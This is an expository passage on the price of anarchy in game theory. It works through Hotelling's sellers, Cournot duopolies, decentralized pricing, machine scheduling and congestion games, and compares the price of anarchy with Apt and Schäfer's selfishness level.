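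| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails | Odd: truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |
| **Even: tails** | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| **Even: truce** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

The players rank the cells in exactly opposite orders. A player who tosses a coin does better than one who offers a truce, whatever the opponent does, so both toss coins and expect 5 each. Yet both would prefer a mutual truce, which gives them 6 each. The price of anarchy is 12/10 = 1.2, and unlike the clerk's 1.98, it measures a loss to both players. Adler and colleagues mention the definition of strict competition that covers only pure strategies and dismiss it as a generalisation "of no interest". The difference matters for the price of anarchy because a game that is strictly competitive only in this weaker sense can leave both players worse off than they need to be.

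### Hotelling's two sellers

When the players' total payoff is fixed, researchers usually count the welfare of the people the players serve. The standard example is from Harold Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929). Customers are spread evenly along a street of length 1, two sellers each choose a location, and every customer buys from the nearer seller. If both sellers choose the same place, they share the customers equally.

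The only pure equilibrium has both sellers at the centre. If they stand apart, either one could win customers by moving closer to the other. If they share a point away from the centre, either could win more than half the customers by taking a small step towards the centre. When both are at the centre, each serves half the customers, and a seller who moved left to a point y would serve only those up to halfway between y and 1/2, which is less than half. Randomising adds no other equilibria, because a seller at the centre wins more than half the customers against a rival anywhere else.

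The customers now travel 1/4 on average. If the sellers stood at 1/4 and 3/4, the average would be 1/8, which is the minimum. The price of anarchy is therefore (1/4)/(1/8) = 2. Since there is only one equilibrium, the price of stability is also 2. The ratio is the same for the longest journey, which is 1/2 at equilibrium and would be 1/4 with the sellers at 1/4 and 3/4.

The sellers' total never changes in this calculation, and each seller still serves half the street at the optimum. But customers between 3/8 and 5/8, a quarter of the street, walk further at the optimum than when both sellers are at the centre.

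The answer also depends on what customers care about. *Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy* (Anshelevich, Lin and Prisament, 2026) studies customers who like to find several shops in one place, as in a mall. A customer's cost is the distance to a location divided by the number of shops there, and each customer goes wherever this cost is lowest. With both sellers at the centre, each customer's cost is half the distance, and the average is 1/8. The average is also 1/8 with one seller at 1/4 and the other at 3/4, and the paper proves that no placement of two shops gives a lower average.

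With this change, when two sellers stand apart, each location has one shop, so customers go to the nearer one as before. When the sellers stand together, they share all the customers. They therefore have the same payoffs and the same single equilibrium as in Hotelling's game, but the price of anarchy is now 1 instead of 2 because the customers' costs are different.

Hotelling's game has no pure equilibrium for three sellers, whereas the mall version has an optimal one for any number of sellers, with every shop at the centre. The mall version can also have worse equilibria. Four sellers can settle in pairs at 7/32 and 25/32, slightly too far out, which makes the customers' cost 65/64 of the optimum. This is the worst known case, and the best proven upper limit for any number of sellers is 225/64, or about 3.5.

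### A duopoly judged in two ways

In Hotelling's game, only the customers can gain from a planner. In most markets the sellers' total profit also varies, and a planner who counts only the sellers may want the opposite of one who counts everyone. A clear example is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms make the same product and choose how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything sells.

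Suppose two firms produce at no cost and sell at a price of 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. A firm that produces q while its rival produces r earns q(1 − q − r), which is highest at q = (1 − r)/2. At equilibrium each firm produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9. Customers also gain, because most would have paid more than 1/3. Their total gain, the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay, is Q²/2.

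| | Output | Price | Firms' profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms act as one** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| **Duopoly equilibrium** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| **Best for everyone together** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The price of anarchy is 9/8 whether the objective is the total, which gives (1/2)/(4/9), or the firms' profit, which gives (1/4)/(2/9). However, a planner maximizing the total would raise output from 2/3 to 1, while one maximizing profit would cut it to 1/2. The ratios match because both objectives are parabolas that equal zero at zero output, and equilibrium output differs from each optimum by a third of that optimum. In both cases the loss is (1/3)², or 1/9, of the maximum.

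This coincidence disappears with more firms. With ten identical firms, competition raises total output to 10/11, so the price of anarchy is 1.008 if customers' welfare counts along with profits and 3.03 if only profits count.

Both objectives appear in the literature. Apt and Schäfer count only the firms, so the price at their social optimum is higher than at equilibrium. Their measure of selfishness is infinite for this game, even though the firms lose only 1/9 of their possible profit at equilibrium. At the output that maximises joint profit, a small increase by one firm raises its own profit at a steady rate but hardly changes the joint total, which is at its peak. No share of the joint profit, however large, can therefore offset the firm's incentive to produce more.

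Tsitsiklis and Xu (2013), in *Profit loss in Cournot oligopolies*, suggest a use for the ratio that counts only firms. It is the factor by which a cartel could raise the firms' profits, so a regulator could use it to judge how tempting collusion is. In the duopoly above, colluding would raise their profits by 12.5%. The temptation can be greater if one firm has a higher cost per unit, because the cartel would also move all production to the lower-cost firm. Tsitsiklis and Xu prove that with two firms and a straight-line demand curve, the ratio is at most 5/4. A duopoly reaches this limit if production is free for one firm and costs the other 1/5 per unit.

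### How the duopoly's loss depends on demand

When customers' welfare counts, unequal costs also raise the ratio. Suppose that one firm produces for free and the other pays c per unit, with the price still 1 − Q. Total welfare at equilibrium is (8 − 8c + 11c²)/18, which is lowest at c = 4/11, where the price of anarchy is 11/8, compared with 9/8 for equal costs. Part of the loss arises because the market produces too little, and the rest because the expensive firm makes some of what the cheap firm could have made. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *Efficiency Loss in Cournot Games*, proved that with a straight-line demand curve and costs that rise at least in proportion to output, the ratio is at most 3/2 for any number of firms. It approaches 3/2 when one cheap firm shares the market with many small, expensive ones.

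When many firms have high costs, a cartel can be better for society than competition. *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand* (Tsitsiklis and Xu, 2012) gives an example with ten firms in which competition achieves 56/81 (about 69%) of the highest possible total welfare, while a cartel achieves 75% because it leaves all production to the lowest-cost firm. With two firms, the same family of examples gives the equal-cost duopoly, where competition achieves 89% and a cartel 75%.

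Tsitsiklis and Xu mainly study demand curves on which the price falls steeply at first and then more slowly as output grows. They compare the slope of the demand curve at the equilibrium, c, with its average slope between the equilibrium and the social optimum, d. If c is much larger than d, each firm limits its output because one more unit would lower the price sharply, and many customers who would pay something for the good get nothing at the equilibrium. Tsitsiklis and Xu prove that the price of anarchy is at most a certain function of c/d.

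| c/d | Upper limit on the price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 1.5 |
| 2.72 (enough for any logarithmic demand curve) | 1.91 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 |

When c/d is at least 3, the upper bound is 1 + (c/d)/3, which increases indefinitely with c/d. It holds for any number of firms, and Tsitsiklis and Xu do not know whether it is the lowest possible bound.

The loss itself can also grow without end, even with two identical firms and free production. Let the price be 1 − Q up to an output of 2/3, as before, and 1/(9Q − 3) from there to some output M, after which it continues in a straight line down to zero. Each firm producing 1/3 is still an equilibrium. If one of them expands until the total is Q, it sells Q − 1/3 units at a price of 1/(9Q − 3), which brings in 1/9, exactly what it earned before. So neither firm gains by serving the long tail of customers who would pay a little,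 and the total that society misses grows with the length of the tail. The price of anarchy is

9/8 + ¼ ln(3M − 1),

which is 1.97 for M = 10 and 3.13 for M = 1,000. With M = 10, c/d is 57 and the general limit is 20, so in this example the limit is far above the actual loss.

Demand that curves the other way can cause a different kind of loss. In another of their examples, customers will pay 1 per unit up to a total of 1 unit, beyond which the price falls with slope m > 2. The first firm has a cost of 1 per unit, so its output adds nothing to the total gain. The second has a cost of x² for x units, and ideally it would produce 1/2 and create a gain of 1/4. In one equilibrium, the first firm makes 1 − 1/m and the second only 1/m. The second firm does not expand because extra output would make the price fall steeply. Total output and price are both efficient, so the loss comes entirely from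 the first firm making most of the output. The price of anarchy is m²/(4(m − 1)), which is 2.8 for m = 10 and 25 for m = 100.

### Products with separate prices

The same kind of game can arise inside a single company if each product has its own manager or pricing software. *Decentralized Multi-product Pricing* (Chen, Jiang and Jasin, 2026) analyses this case and counts only revenue. It notes that firms often let a separate learning algorithm set each product's price, because estimating how every price affects every product takes a great deal of data. Each algorithm raises its own product's revenue and ignores the other products' revenue. Under the conditions below, the algorithms settle at the only equilibrium without any of them knowing the full demand system.

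With two similar products, demand for product 1 can be written as 1 − p₁ + μp₂, and demand for product 2 as 1 − p₂ + μp₁. The number μ, between 0 and 1, measures how many customers switch when the other product's price changes. A manager who looks after product 1 alone sets p₁ = (1 + μp₂)/2, so at equilibrium both prices are 1/(2 − μ). A manager of both would charge 1/(2(1 − μ)), which is higher, because customers who leave one product partly go to the other. The price of anarchy for revenue is

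(2 − μ)²/(4(1 − μ)).

Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the ratio of the maximum possible revenue to the revenue from separate pricing, for any two products whose cross-price effects are at most μ times their own-price effects. Researchers already knew this limit for symmetric substitutes, and the proof extends it to products that affect each other unequally and to some curved demand functions. At μ = 1/2 the limit is 9/8, so separate pricing keeps at least 88.9% of the possible revenue. The limit grows without bound as μ approaches 1.

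We can also include the customers' gain in the ratio, as in the duopoly, again assuming that production costs nothing. At equilibrium customers buy 1/(2 − μ) of each product, compared with 1 if the products were free.

| μ | Separate price | Joint price | Ratio, revenue only | Ratio, customers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 5.00 | 3.03 | 1.01 |

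The two ratios move in opposite directions. At μ = 0.9 the products compete closely, and pricing them separately costs the company two thirds of its possible revenue. But customers pay 0.91 instead of 5, and total welfare in the market is within 1% of its maximum. A company that treated the revenue ratio of 3.03 as waste and had one manager set both prices would make its customers much worse off.

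For products that people use together, such as printers and ink, μ is negative, and joint pricing benefits both the company and its customers. At μ = −1/2, separate managers each charge 0.40, while a joint manager would charge 0.33 for each product, because lowering the printer's price also increases ink sales. Joint pricing raises revenue by about 4%, while customers get lower prices.

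## Small games in which the ratio has no upper limit

The price of anarchy of a duopoly can grow without limit if its demand curve has a long tail or a steep drop. It can also grow without limit in much simpler games, including some in which each of the two players has only two strategies.

### A prisoner's dilemma with almost nothing at the equilibrium

Suppose A and B can each cooperate or defect, with the payoffs below, where ε is a small positive number.

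| | B: cooperate | B: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **A: cooperate** | 1, 1 | 0, 1.5 |
| **A: defect** | 1.5, 0 | ε, ε |

Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, because 1.5 is more than 1 and ε is more than 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, with a total payoff of 2ε, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. The price of anarchy is 1/ε, which is 10 for ε = 0.1 and 1,000 for ε = 0.001. The price of stability is the same, because there is only one equilibrium.

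Changing the rules of play does not help. If A moves first, B defects whatever A does, so A gets ε by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Players who learn also end up defecting, because a player who sometimes cooperated would have earned more by always defecting. For the same reason, no coarse correlated equilibrium includes any cooperation.

The ratio has no limit because the equilibrium condition depends only on how ε compares with the 0 a player would get by cooperating alone, not on the payoff of 1 from mutual cooperation.

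This comparison does matter in the public goods game, a similar game that Apt and Schäfer also analyse. In the two-player version, each player has an amount b and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. An authority multiplies the pot by a number c between 1 and 2 and splits it equally. Each unit that a player puts in returns only c/2 to that player, so neither contributes and both keep b. If both contributed everything, each would get cb. The price of anarchy is therefore c, which is always below 2. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not contributing, but a player who contributes everything alone still gets cb/2, half of what each would get if both contributed everything.

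### Two jobs on the wrong machines

In the prisoner's dilemma, the good outcome is not an equilibrium. The ratio can also be unlimited when the good outcome is an equilibrium but the players are at a different one. Suppose two people each have a computing job to run on one of two machines. Job A takes ε minutes on machine 1 and 1 minute on machine 2, and job B takes 1 minute on machine 1 and ε minutes on machine 2. Each person waits until their machine has finished all the jobs on it, so the delays are as follows.

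| | B: machine 1 | B: machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A: machine 1** | 1 + ε, 1 + ε | ε, ε |
| **A: machine 2** | 1, 1 | 1 + ε, 1 + ε |

The best outcome puts each job on its fast machine, and this is an equilibrium. The swapped assignment, in which both wait one minute, is also an equilibrium, because if A moved back to machine 1, that machine would run both jobs and A would wait 1 + ε minutes. Over pure equilibria, the price of anarchy is 1/ε, whether the social objective is the longest delay or the total, and the price of stability is 1. If a job takes one second on its fast machine and one minute on the slow one, the price of anarchy is 60.

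The ratio is unlimited only because the gap between the machines is. Chen, Penna and Xu (2017), in *Selfish Jobs with Favorite Machines*, studied two machines and any number of jobs, each of which takes s times as long on one machine as on its favourite. They proved that the price of anarchy for the longest delay, over pure equilibria, is exactly

(s³ + s² + s + 1)/(s² + s + 1).

This equals s + 1/(s² + s + 1), so the two-job game, with a ratio of s, is almost the worst case. At s = 1 the machines are identical and the formula gives 4/3, the same as for two identical links. At s = 10 it gives about 10.01.

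It also matters that the jobs run fastest on different machines. If one machine is faster than the other by the same factor for every job, the ratio over pure equilibria is at most the golden ratio, about 1.618, however large that factor is.

Both people would gain if they swapped machines together, and neither would then want to go back. Their current assignment is therefore not a strong equilibrium, which is an outcome that no group of players can leave to the benefit of every member. With two machines, the longest delay in the worst strong equilibrium is at most twice the optimum for any processing times. In the model with favourite machines, Chen, Penna and Xu show that this delay is at most 1 + 1/s times the optimum, so the ratio falls towards 1 as the ordinary price of anarchy rises.

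Strong equilibria always exist in scheduling games, but the prisoner's dilemma has none. If both players defect, both would gain by switching to cooperation together, and in every other outcome at least one player would gain by defecting alone.

### Letting the jobs choose in turn

Strong equilibrium assumes that players can make agreements. Paes Leme and colleagues found that having the players choose one after the other rules out the swapped assignment without this assumption.

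Suppose A chooses first. If A takes machine 1, B would wait ε on machine 2 and 1 + ε on machine 1, so B takes machine 2 and A waits ε. If A takes machine 2, B would wait 1 on machine 1 and 1 + ε on machine 2, so B takes machine 1 and A waits 1. A therefore takes machine 1, and both jobs run where they are fastest. The swapped assignment could occur only if A believed that B would use machine 1 regardless, but B would have no reason to do so once A was there.

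Moving in turn does not make every game with two jobs efficient. Suppose the processing times, in minutes, are as follows.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Job A** | 1 | 0.99 |
| **Job B** | 1.98 | 1 |

The best assignment puts A on machine 1 and B on machine 2, with a longest delay of 1 minute. But if A chooses first and takes machine 2, B would wait 1.99 minutes there and 1.98 on machine 1, so B takes machine 1. Compared with the best assignment, A saves 0.01 minutes and B waits almost a minute longer. The ratio is 1.98, and similar examples have ratios as close to 2 as we like.

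With two jobs, however, the ratio cannot exceed 2. Let the longest delay at the optimum be 1 minute, and suppose A takes the machine that the optimum gives it. B can then keep its delay to at most 1 by doing the same, so B's best choice gives it a delay of at most 1. If B chooses A's machine, both wait at most 1. If B chooses another machine, A waits only for its own job, which takes at most 1. A can therefore secure a delay of at most 1, and will not choose a machine where it would wait longer. So A's job takes at most 1 on the machine A chooses, and B can keep its delay to at most 2 by using the machine that the optimum gives it.

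Paes Leme and colleagues proved a general bound for n jobs and m machines, based on the same idea that each player can secure a reasonable delay. Their claim is that if the longest load so far is L and k jobs have yet to choose, the final longest load is at most

L + 2ᵏ⁻¹ × T,

where T is the sum of those jobs' shortest possible processing times. For the last job this is clear, because it can always go to its fastest machine. Now suppose the claim holds for k − 1 jobs, and the next of k jobs has a shortest time of t, while the others' shortest times add up to T′. If this job takes its fastest machine, the longest load becomes at most L + t, and by the claim the final longest load is at most L + t + 2ᵏ⁻² × T′. The job will choose another machine only if its delay there is no longer than this, so in either case the longest load just after its choice is also at most L + t + 2ᵏ⁻² × T′. The remaining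 jobs add at most another 2ᵏ⁻² × T′, for a total of at most L + t + 2ᵏ⁻¹ × T′, which proves the claim for k jobs.

At the start L is zero. The shortest times of all the jobs add up to at most m times the optimum, because the optimum must fit all the work onto m machines. The ratio for moving in turn is therefore at most m × 2ⁿ⁻¹. For two jobs and two machines this limit is 4, twice the true value, but it does not depend on the processing times. The ratio for simultaneous choice has no such limit.

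The loss grows with the number of jobs. In *Sequential Solutions in Machine Scheduling Games*, Giessler, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2016) report an improved upper limit of 2ⁿ on the ratio for n jobs, and examples with many machines in which the ratio grows exponentially with the square root of n. For two machines, Hassin and Yovel had found a ratio of 3 and conjectured that it was the highest possible. Giessler and colleagues disproved this with a five-job example whose ratio can be made arbitrarily close to 4, and showed that the ratio keeps growing at least in proportion to the number of jobs. Their general example depends on how players choose between equally good machines. *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games* (2025) records a much lower limit for m identical machines, where the ratio is at most 2 − 1/m for jobs arriving in any order.

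The order of moves can decide the outcome. In the example with a ratio of 1.98, if B chooses first, B takes machine 2 and A then takes machine 1, which is optimal. Giessler and colleagues proved that, with two machines, an authority that picks the next player after seeing the earlier choices can always reach the optimum, even though it cannot tell players which machine to use. An authority that must fix the order in advance can keep the ratio to at most n/2 + 1. With three machines, even an authority that adapts the order may end up at 3/2 times the optimum.

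In other kinds of games, moving in turn can do great harm. In the following game, the numbers are payoffs.

| | B: left | B: right |
|---|---|---|
| **A: top** | 3, 100 | 5, 99 |
| **A: bottom** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |

If the players move simultaneously, A plays top, which is better for A whatever B does, and B replies with left. The total is 103, and the best possible is 104. If A moves first, A does better by playing bottom, because B then plays right and A gets 4 instead of 3. The total falls to 5, and the ratio rises from 1.01 to 20.8. Replacing B's payoffs of 100 and 99 with larger numbers makes the ratio as large as we like.

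Bottom and right is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, since A would switch to top. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (2022) notes that the same can happen even in network routing games. The example game also has a potential, like the cost-sharing games with cables. Its values are 3 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row, and when one player switches, the value changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Paes Leme and colleagues acknowledge that sequential play can be arbitrarily worse in potential games generally, and expect it to help only in natural subclasses.

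### Subtracting a constant from every delay

Adding the same number of years to both prisoners' sentences lowered the price of anarchy without changing their choices. Subtracting a constant from every cost raises the ratio and can make it unlimited. In the game with two identical links, where a player has a delay of 1 alone and 2 when sharing, the ratio is 1.5 if both players choose by tossing a coin. Subtracting 0.9 from every delay lowers both links' delays by the same amount, so the equilibria stay the same. But a player now waits 0.1 alone and 1.1 when sharing, so the average after coin tosses is 0.6 and the ratio is 6. Subtracting 0.99 instead makes the ratio 51.

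Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, used shifts like this to question a well-known guarantee for congestion games. In these games, players choose sets of resources, and each resource costs more the more players use it. If the cost of a resource with x users is ax + b, and neither a nor b is negative, the price of anarchy for the total cost is at most 5/2 for any number of players. Piliouras and colleagues kept every cost positive and increasing, but allowed the intercept b to be negative. An example is a delay of x − 0.99 on each link, which is negative only when the link is empty and nobody experiences it.

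They also found a game in which the ratio for pure equilibria has no upper limit. Each player has two strategies, and the costs are as follows, with w greater than 1.

| | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | w + 1, w + 1 | w, w |
| **Row: B** | 1, 1 | w + 1, w + 1 |

One pure equilibrium costs each player w and the other costs each player 1, so the ratio is w. To turn the table into a congestion game, Piliouras and colleagues used one resource for each cell. Each strategy uses the two resources in its row or column, so the players share only the resource of the cell they choose together, and each uses one other resource alone. A resource costs a small amount δ if one player uses it. If both use it, it costs each of them the number in its cell minus δ. With w = 10 and δ = 0.25, the resource for the bad equilibrium costs 9.5x − 9.25 per player, where x is the number of players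 using it. This is 0.25 for one player and 9.75 for two.

If w = 1/ε, this is the game with two jobs and two machines, but with every delay multiplied by w. The same game therefore shows that the ratio has no upper limit in either scheduling games or congestion games with negative intercepts.

Piliouras and colleagues, who also argue that the worst equilibria are often unstable when players learn, then asked how bad the outcome is on average. They assumed that the players start from a random pair of mixed strategies and gradually shift towards whatever costs less, according to a smooth version of exponential weights. They then weighted each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead to it. In this game, at least w/(w + 1) of the starting points lead to the good equilibrium. Even if all the others lead to the bad one, the average cost is at most

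w/(w + 1) × 1 + 1/(w + 1) × w = 2w/(w + 1)

times the optimum, which is always less than 2. As w grows, the bad equilibrium gets worse, but proportionally fewer starting points lead to it. For w = 2, the exact shares are 73.6% and 26.4%, and the average ratio is about 1.26.

This result also fails when costs are shifted. Subtracting 1 − ε from every cost in the game with w = 2 leaves the learning process unchanged, so the shares stay the same. But the good equilibrium now costs ε and the bad one 1 + ε, so the average ratio is 1 + 0.264/ε. This is about 27 for ε = 0.01 and grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

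### When zero means something

A natural objection is that nobody can subtract 0.99 minutes from a real journey. If costs are minutes or money, zero is not arbitrary, and a wait of 1 minute really is 100 times as long as a wait of 0.01 minutes. Piliouras and colleagues accept that the ratio assumes exact measurements, but answer that exactly measured costs can also have negative intercepts. Suppose a machine takes 1 second for a single task and 2 more seconds for each additional task, because it has to be set up again. Its delay for x tasks is then 2x − 1, and a theorem that requires a non-negative intercept does not cover it.

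This answer limits the theorem without undermining the ratio. For two players and two identical links with a delay of ax + b, the ratio at the mixed equilibrium is

(1.5a + b)/(a + b).

The ratio is 1.5 for b = 0 and 2 for the machine with a set-up time, and it grows without limit only as b approaches −a, when one user hardly waits at all. A non-negative intercept means that a second user can at most double the delay. We can measure whether this is true of a particular road or machine, and where it is false, the larger ratio describes a real loss.

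The objection is much stronger when payoffs only record preferences. The players' choices show how much better one option is than another, but not where zero lies. Two people who study the same behaviour but put zero in different places would calculate different, equally valid prices of anarchy.

Even when we measure in minutes, the ratio depends on which minutes we count. If two commuters each drive for 10 minutes instead of 1, the ratio is 10. If we also count a 20-minute walk that each makes whichever road they take, the ratio is 30/21, or about 1.43. Each commuter loses 9 minutes either way, so the difference in minutes is worth reporting too.

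### A measure that ignores constants

Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level is the smallest fraction α of the players' total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make a social optimum a pure equilibrium. Unlike the price of anarchy, it does not change when every payoff rises by the same amount. With two players, adding a constant h to every payoff raises what each player receives by h + 2αh in every outcome, so it does not affect their choices.

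For the prisoner's dilemma, let a player who defects alone get 1 + x, where x is between 0 and 1. Against a cooperator, a player receives 1 + 2α by cooperating and (1 + x) + α(1 + x) by defecting. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if α is at least x/(1 − x), which is 1 in the table above, where x is 0.5. The payoff from mutual defection, ε, determines the price of anarchy, 1/ε, but does not affect this threshold. Apt and Schäfer use this game to show that every positive selfishness level can occur with every price of stability above 1.

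We can also read the selfishness level as a sharing rule. If we scale payoffs so that the total stays the same, each player gives the other a fraction α/(1 + 2α) of their payoff, which is a third when α = 1. A lone defector with 1.5 then keeps 1, the same as each player gets by cooperating, and so has no reason to defect.

The selfishness level is especially useful when the price of anarchy is infinite. Suppose each player can give up c so that the other gains a larger amount b. Neither does so at equilibrium, so the total payoff is zero and the price of anarchy is infinite for any such b and c. The selfishness level is c/(b − c), which is 1 if b is twice c and 0.1 if b is 11 times c.

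The two measures can also move in opposite directions.

| Game | Price of anarchy (pure equilibria) | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma, ε = 0.01, x = 0.5** | 100 | 1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, ε = 0.01, x = 0.9** | 100 | 9 |
| **Two jobs, ε = 0.01** | 100 | 0 |
| **Public goods, c = 1.1** | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| **Public goods, c = 1.9** | 1.9 | 0.06 |

In the public goods game, contributing is barely worthwhile when the multiplier c is 1.1, so little is lost when nobody contributes, but it takes a large share of the total payoff to make anyone contribute. When c is 1.9, more is lost, but a very small share is enough. Apt and Schäfer note that experiments have also found less free riding when the multiplier is higher.

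Like the price of stability, this measure depends on whether some equilibrium is optimal and does not account for bad equilibria, which is why the two-job game has level 0. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but found that this is not always meaningful. No value of α would achieve it in the two-job game. A job that leaves the swapped assignment raises its own delay from 1 to 1 + ε and the total from 2 to 2 + 2ε, so even a player who cares only about the total would stay.

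The selfishness level also changes if we add a term that depends only on the other player's choice, even though this does not change the equilibria. Suppose each player has 1 and can spend it to give the other 2. In equilibrium nobody spends, but each would have 2 if both did, so the price of anarchy is 2 and the selfishness level is 1. If spending the money destroyed it instead, each player would have the same incentive to keep it, but keeping it would be optimal, so the price of anarchy would be 1 and the selfishness level 0. No measure of social loss can depend only on the players' incentives, because the benefit each player gives the other does not affect those incentives.

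### What a bound requires

An equilibrium guarantees only that no player would gain by changing strategy alone. To bound the price of anarchy, we also need to know how a player who changes alone would do compared with the optimum. Suppose that, in some class of games, a player who switches to their part of the optimum while the other stays put always gets at least a fraction f of their payoff at the optimum. At an equilibrium each player does at least as well as by switching, so each gets at least that fraction, and the price of anarchy is at most 1/f. Similarly, if a player's cost after switching is never more than K times their cost at the optimum, the price of anarchy is at most K.

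In the public goods game, f is 1/2, which gives the limit of 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, f is 0, because a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. In the two-job game, K is (1 + ε)/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. If the two jobs take equally long on their fast machines and at most s times as long on their slow ones, K is at most 1 + s, close to the ratio of s that the swapped assignment can reach. Subtracting a constant from every delay makes K larger, because it removes nearly all the optimal delay but only part of the delay from switching. A non-negative intercept prevents this because a second user then at most doubles the delay.

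The ratio can also have no upper limit in markets. This can happen when two firms compete for customers in a network and each additional neighbour who adopts a product has more influence than the one before. It can also happen in an auction, where a bidder who values the item at almost nothing can win by bidding far more than that, because a rival who values it highly would have to pay even more to outbid them.

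## Two players sharing congested resources

In a two-player congestion game, each resource, such as a road on a driver's route, has two costs: c(1) for a player who uses it alone, and c(2) for each player if both use it. Costs are never negative, and c(2) is at least c(1). Each player's cost is the sum of the costs of the resources they use, and the social objective is the two players' total cost. Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973 and proved that they always have a pure equilibrium. His proof uses a potential, like the one for shared cables, that adds c(1) for each resource used by one player and c(1) + c(2) for each resource used by both.

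Suppose two drivers, A and B, travel between the same two towns. A narrow road takes x minutes when x of them use it, and a wide road always takes 2 minutes.

| | B: narrow | B: wide |
|---|---|---|
| **A: narrow** | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **A: wide** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both drivers take the narrow road, each drives for 2 minutes. Neither would save time by switching to the wide road, where the trip would also take 2 minutes, so this is an equilibrium with a total of 4 minutes. If one driver switched, the other would save a minute and the total would fall to 3, the minimum. Using different roads is also an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 4/3 and the price of stability is 1.

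More drivers do not necessarily raise the ratio. *Price of Anarchy* (Kesselheim, 2020) gives a version with four drivers and a wide road that always takes 4 minutes. The total is 16 minutes if all four take the narrow road and 12 if two of them do, so the ratio is again 4/3. The ratio for pure equilibria cannot exceed 4/3 when all players choose one link from the same set and each link has a delay of ax + b, where a and b are not negative. Higher ratios require routes made of several resources, players with different options, or players with different amounts of traffic.

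### The cost of meeting one rival

A player who switches alone to their part of the optimum meets at most one rival on each resource, so the cost of switching is limited, and with it the price of anarchy. Let k be the largest value of c(2)/c(1) among the resources of the game. Then

Let c(n) be a resource's cost to each player when n players use it, and suppose that, for every resource, c(2) is at least c(1) and at most k × c(1). At an equilibrium, player A cannot lower its cost by switching alone to the resources it uses in the optimum. After that switch, A's cost would be at most the sum of c(2) over those resources, which is at most k times the sum of c(1) over them. Since A's cost in the optimum is at least that sum of c(1), A's cost at the equilibrium is at most k times its cost in the optimum.

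The first step follows from the definition of equilibrium. The second holds because B adds at most one user to each resource A uses in the optimum. The third uses the definition of k, and the last holds because A incurs at least c(1) on each of those resources. The same argument applies to B, so the price of anarchy is at most k.

The argument does not depend on what B does, so it also covers mixed equilibria and coarse correlated equilibria. It covers games where the players move in turn, because a player who moves first can take their optimal resources and at worst shares all of them with the other player. The argument bounds each player's delay separately, and the comparison can be with outcomes other than the one with the lowest total delay. The longest delay at an equilibrium is therefore also at most k times the smallest maximum delay that a planner could arrange.

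For a cost of ax + b, with a and b not negative, c(2)/c(1) is (2a + b)/(a + b), which is at most 2 and equals 2 when b is zero. For a cost of x^d, it is 2^d, so 4 for x² and 8 for x³, and no polynomial of degree d with non-negative coefficients exceeds this. If a bridge takes 1 minute for one lorry and 30 minutes for two, c(2)/c(1) is 30. If c(2)/c(1) has no upper limit across a class of games, as when costs can have negative intercepts, the class includes games with an arbitrarily large price of anarchy.

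### A game that reaches the limit

To reach the ratio k, we need a game in which each player stays on resources that are optimal for the other. Take two main roads with the same costs c(1) and c(2). A can use road 1, or road 2 together with a side road only A can reach. B can use road 2, or road 1 together with a side road only B can reach. Each side road costs c(2) − c(1).

In the optimum, A uses road 1, B uses road 2, and each has a cost of c(1). If they swap main roads, each has a cost of c(1) on the main road and c(2) − c(1) on the side road, for a total of c(2). If A went back to road 1, B would be there too, and A's cost would still be c(2). The swapped outcome is therefore an equilibrium, and the ratio is c(2)/c(1). The table below uses a cost of x on the main roads and 1 on the side roads.

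| | B: road 2 | B: road 1 and side road |
|---|---|---|
| **A: road 1** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| **A: road 2 and side road** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |

The price of anarchy is 4/2 = 2, so the limits of 2 for costs of the form ax + b and 2^d for polynomials of degree d are exact. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) also remark, in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, that the ratio for two players and linear costs is exactly 2.

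### How easily players leave the worst equilibrium

In this game, neither player gains or loses by leaving the bad equilibrium. If there is any chance q that B uses road 2, A's expected cost is 2 − q on road 1 and 2 + q on road 2, so A does better on road 1. A is willing to use road 2 only if B is certain to use road 1.

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that whenever a congestion game reaches the highest ratio for its class, every player is indifferent between staying at the worst equilibrium and switching to their part of the optimum. Their theorem holds for convex costs and any number of players, with or without tolls that depend only on a road's own cost function and traffic. For two players without tolls, it also follows from the chain of inequalities above, because a player who strictly preferred to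 stay would make the first inequality strict.

Piliouras and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying learning. They proved that the pure equilibria that show the known bounds to be tight in congestion games are unstable, so players who adjust gradually reach them from almost no starting point. Each switch that lowers a player's own cost also lowers the potential, yet in some standard examples these equilibria have the highest potential of any outcome. In the game above, the potential is 2 at the optimum and 4 at every other outcome, including the bad equilibrium.

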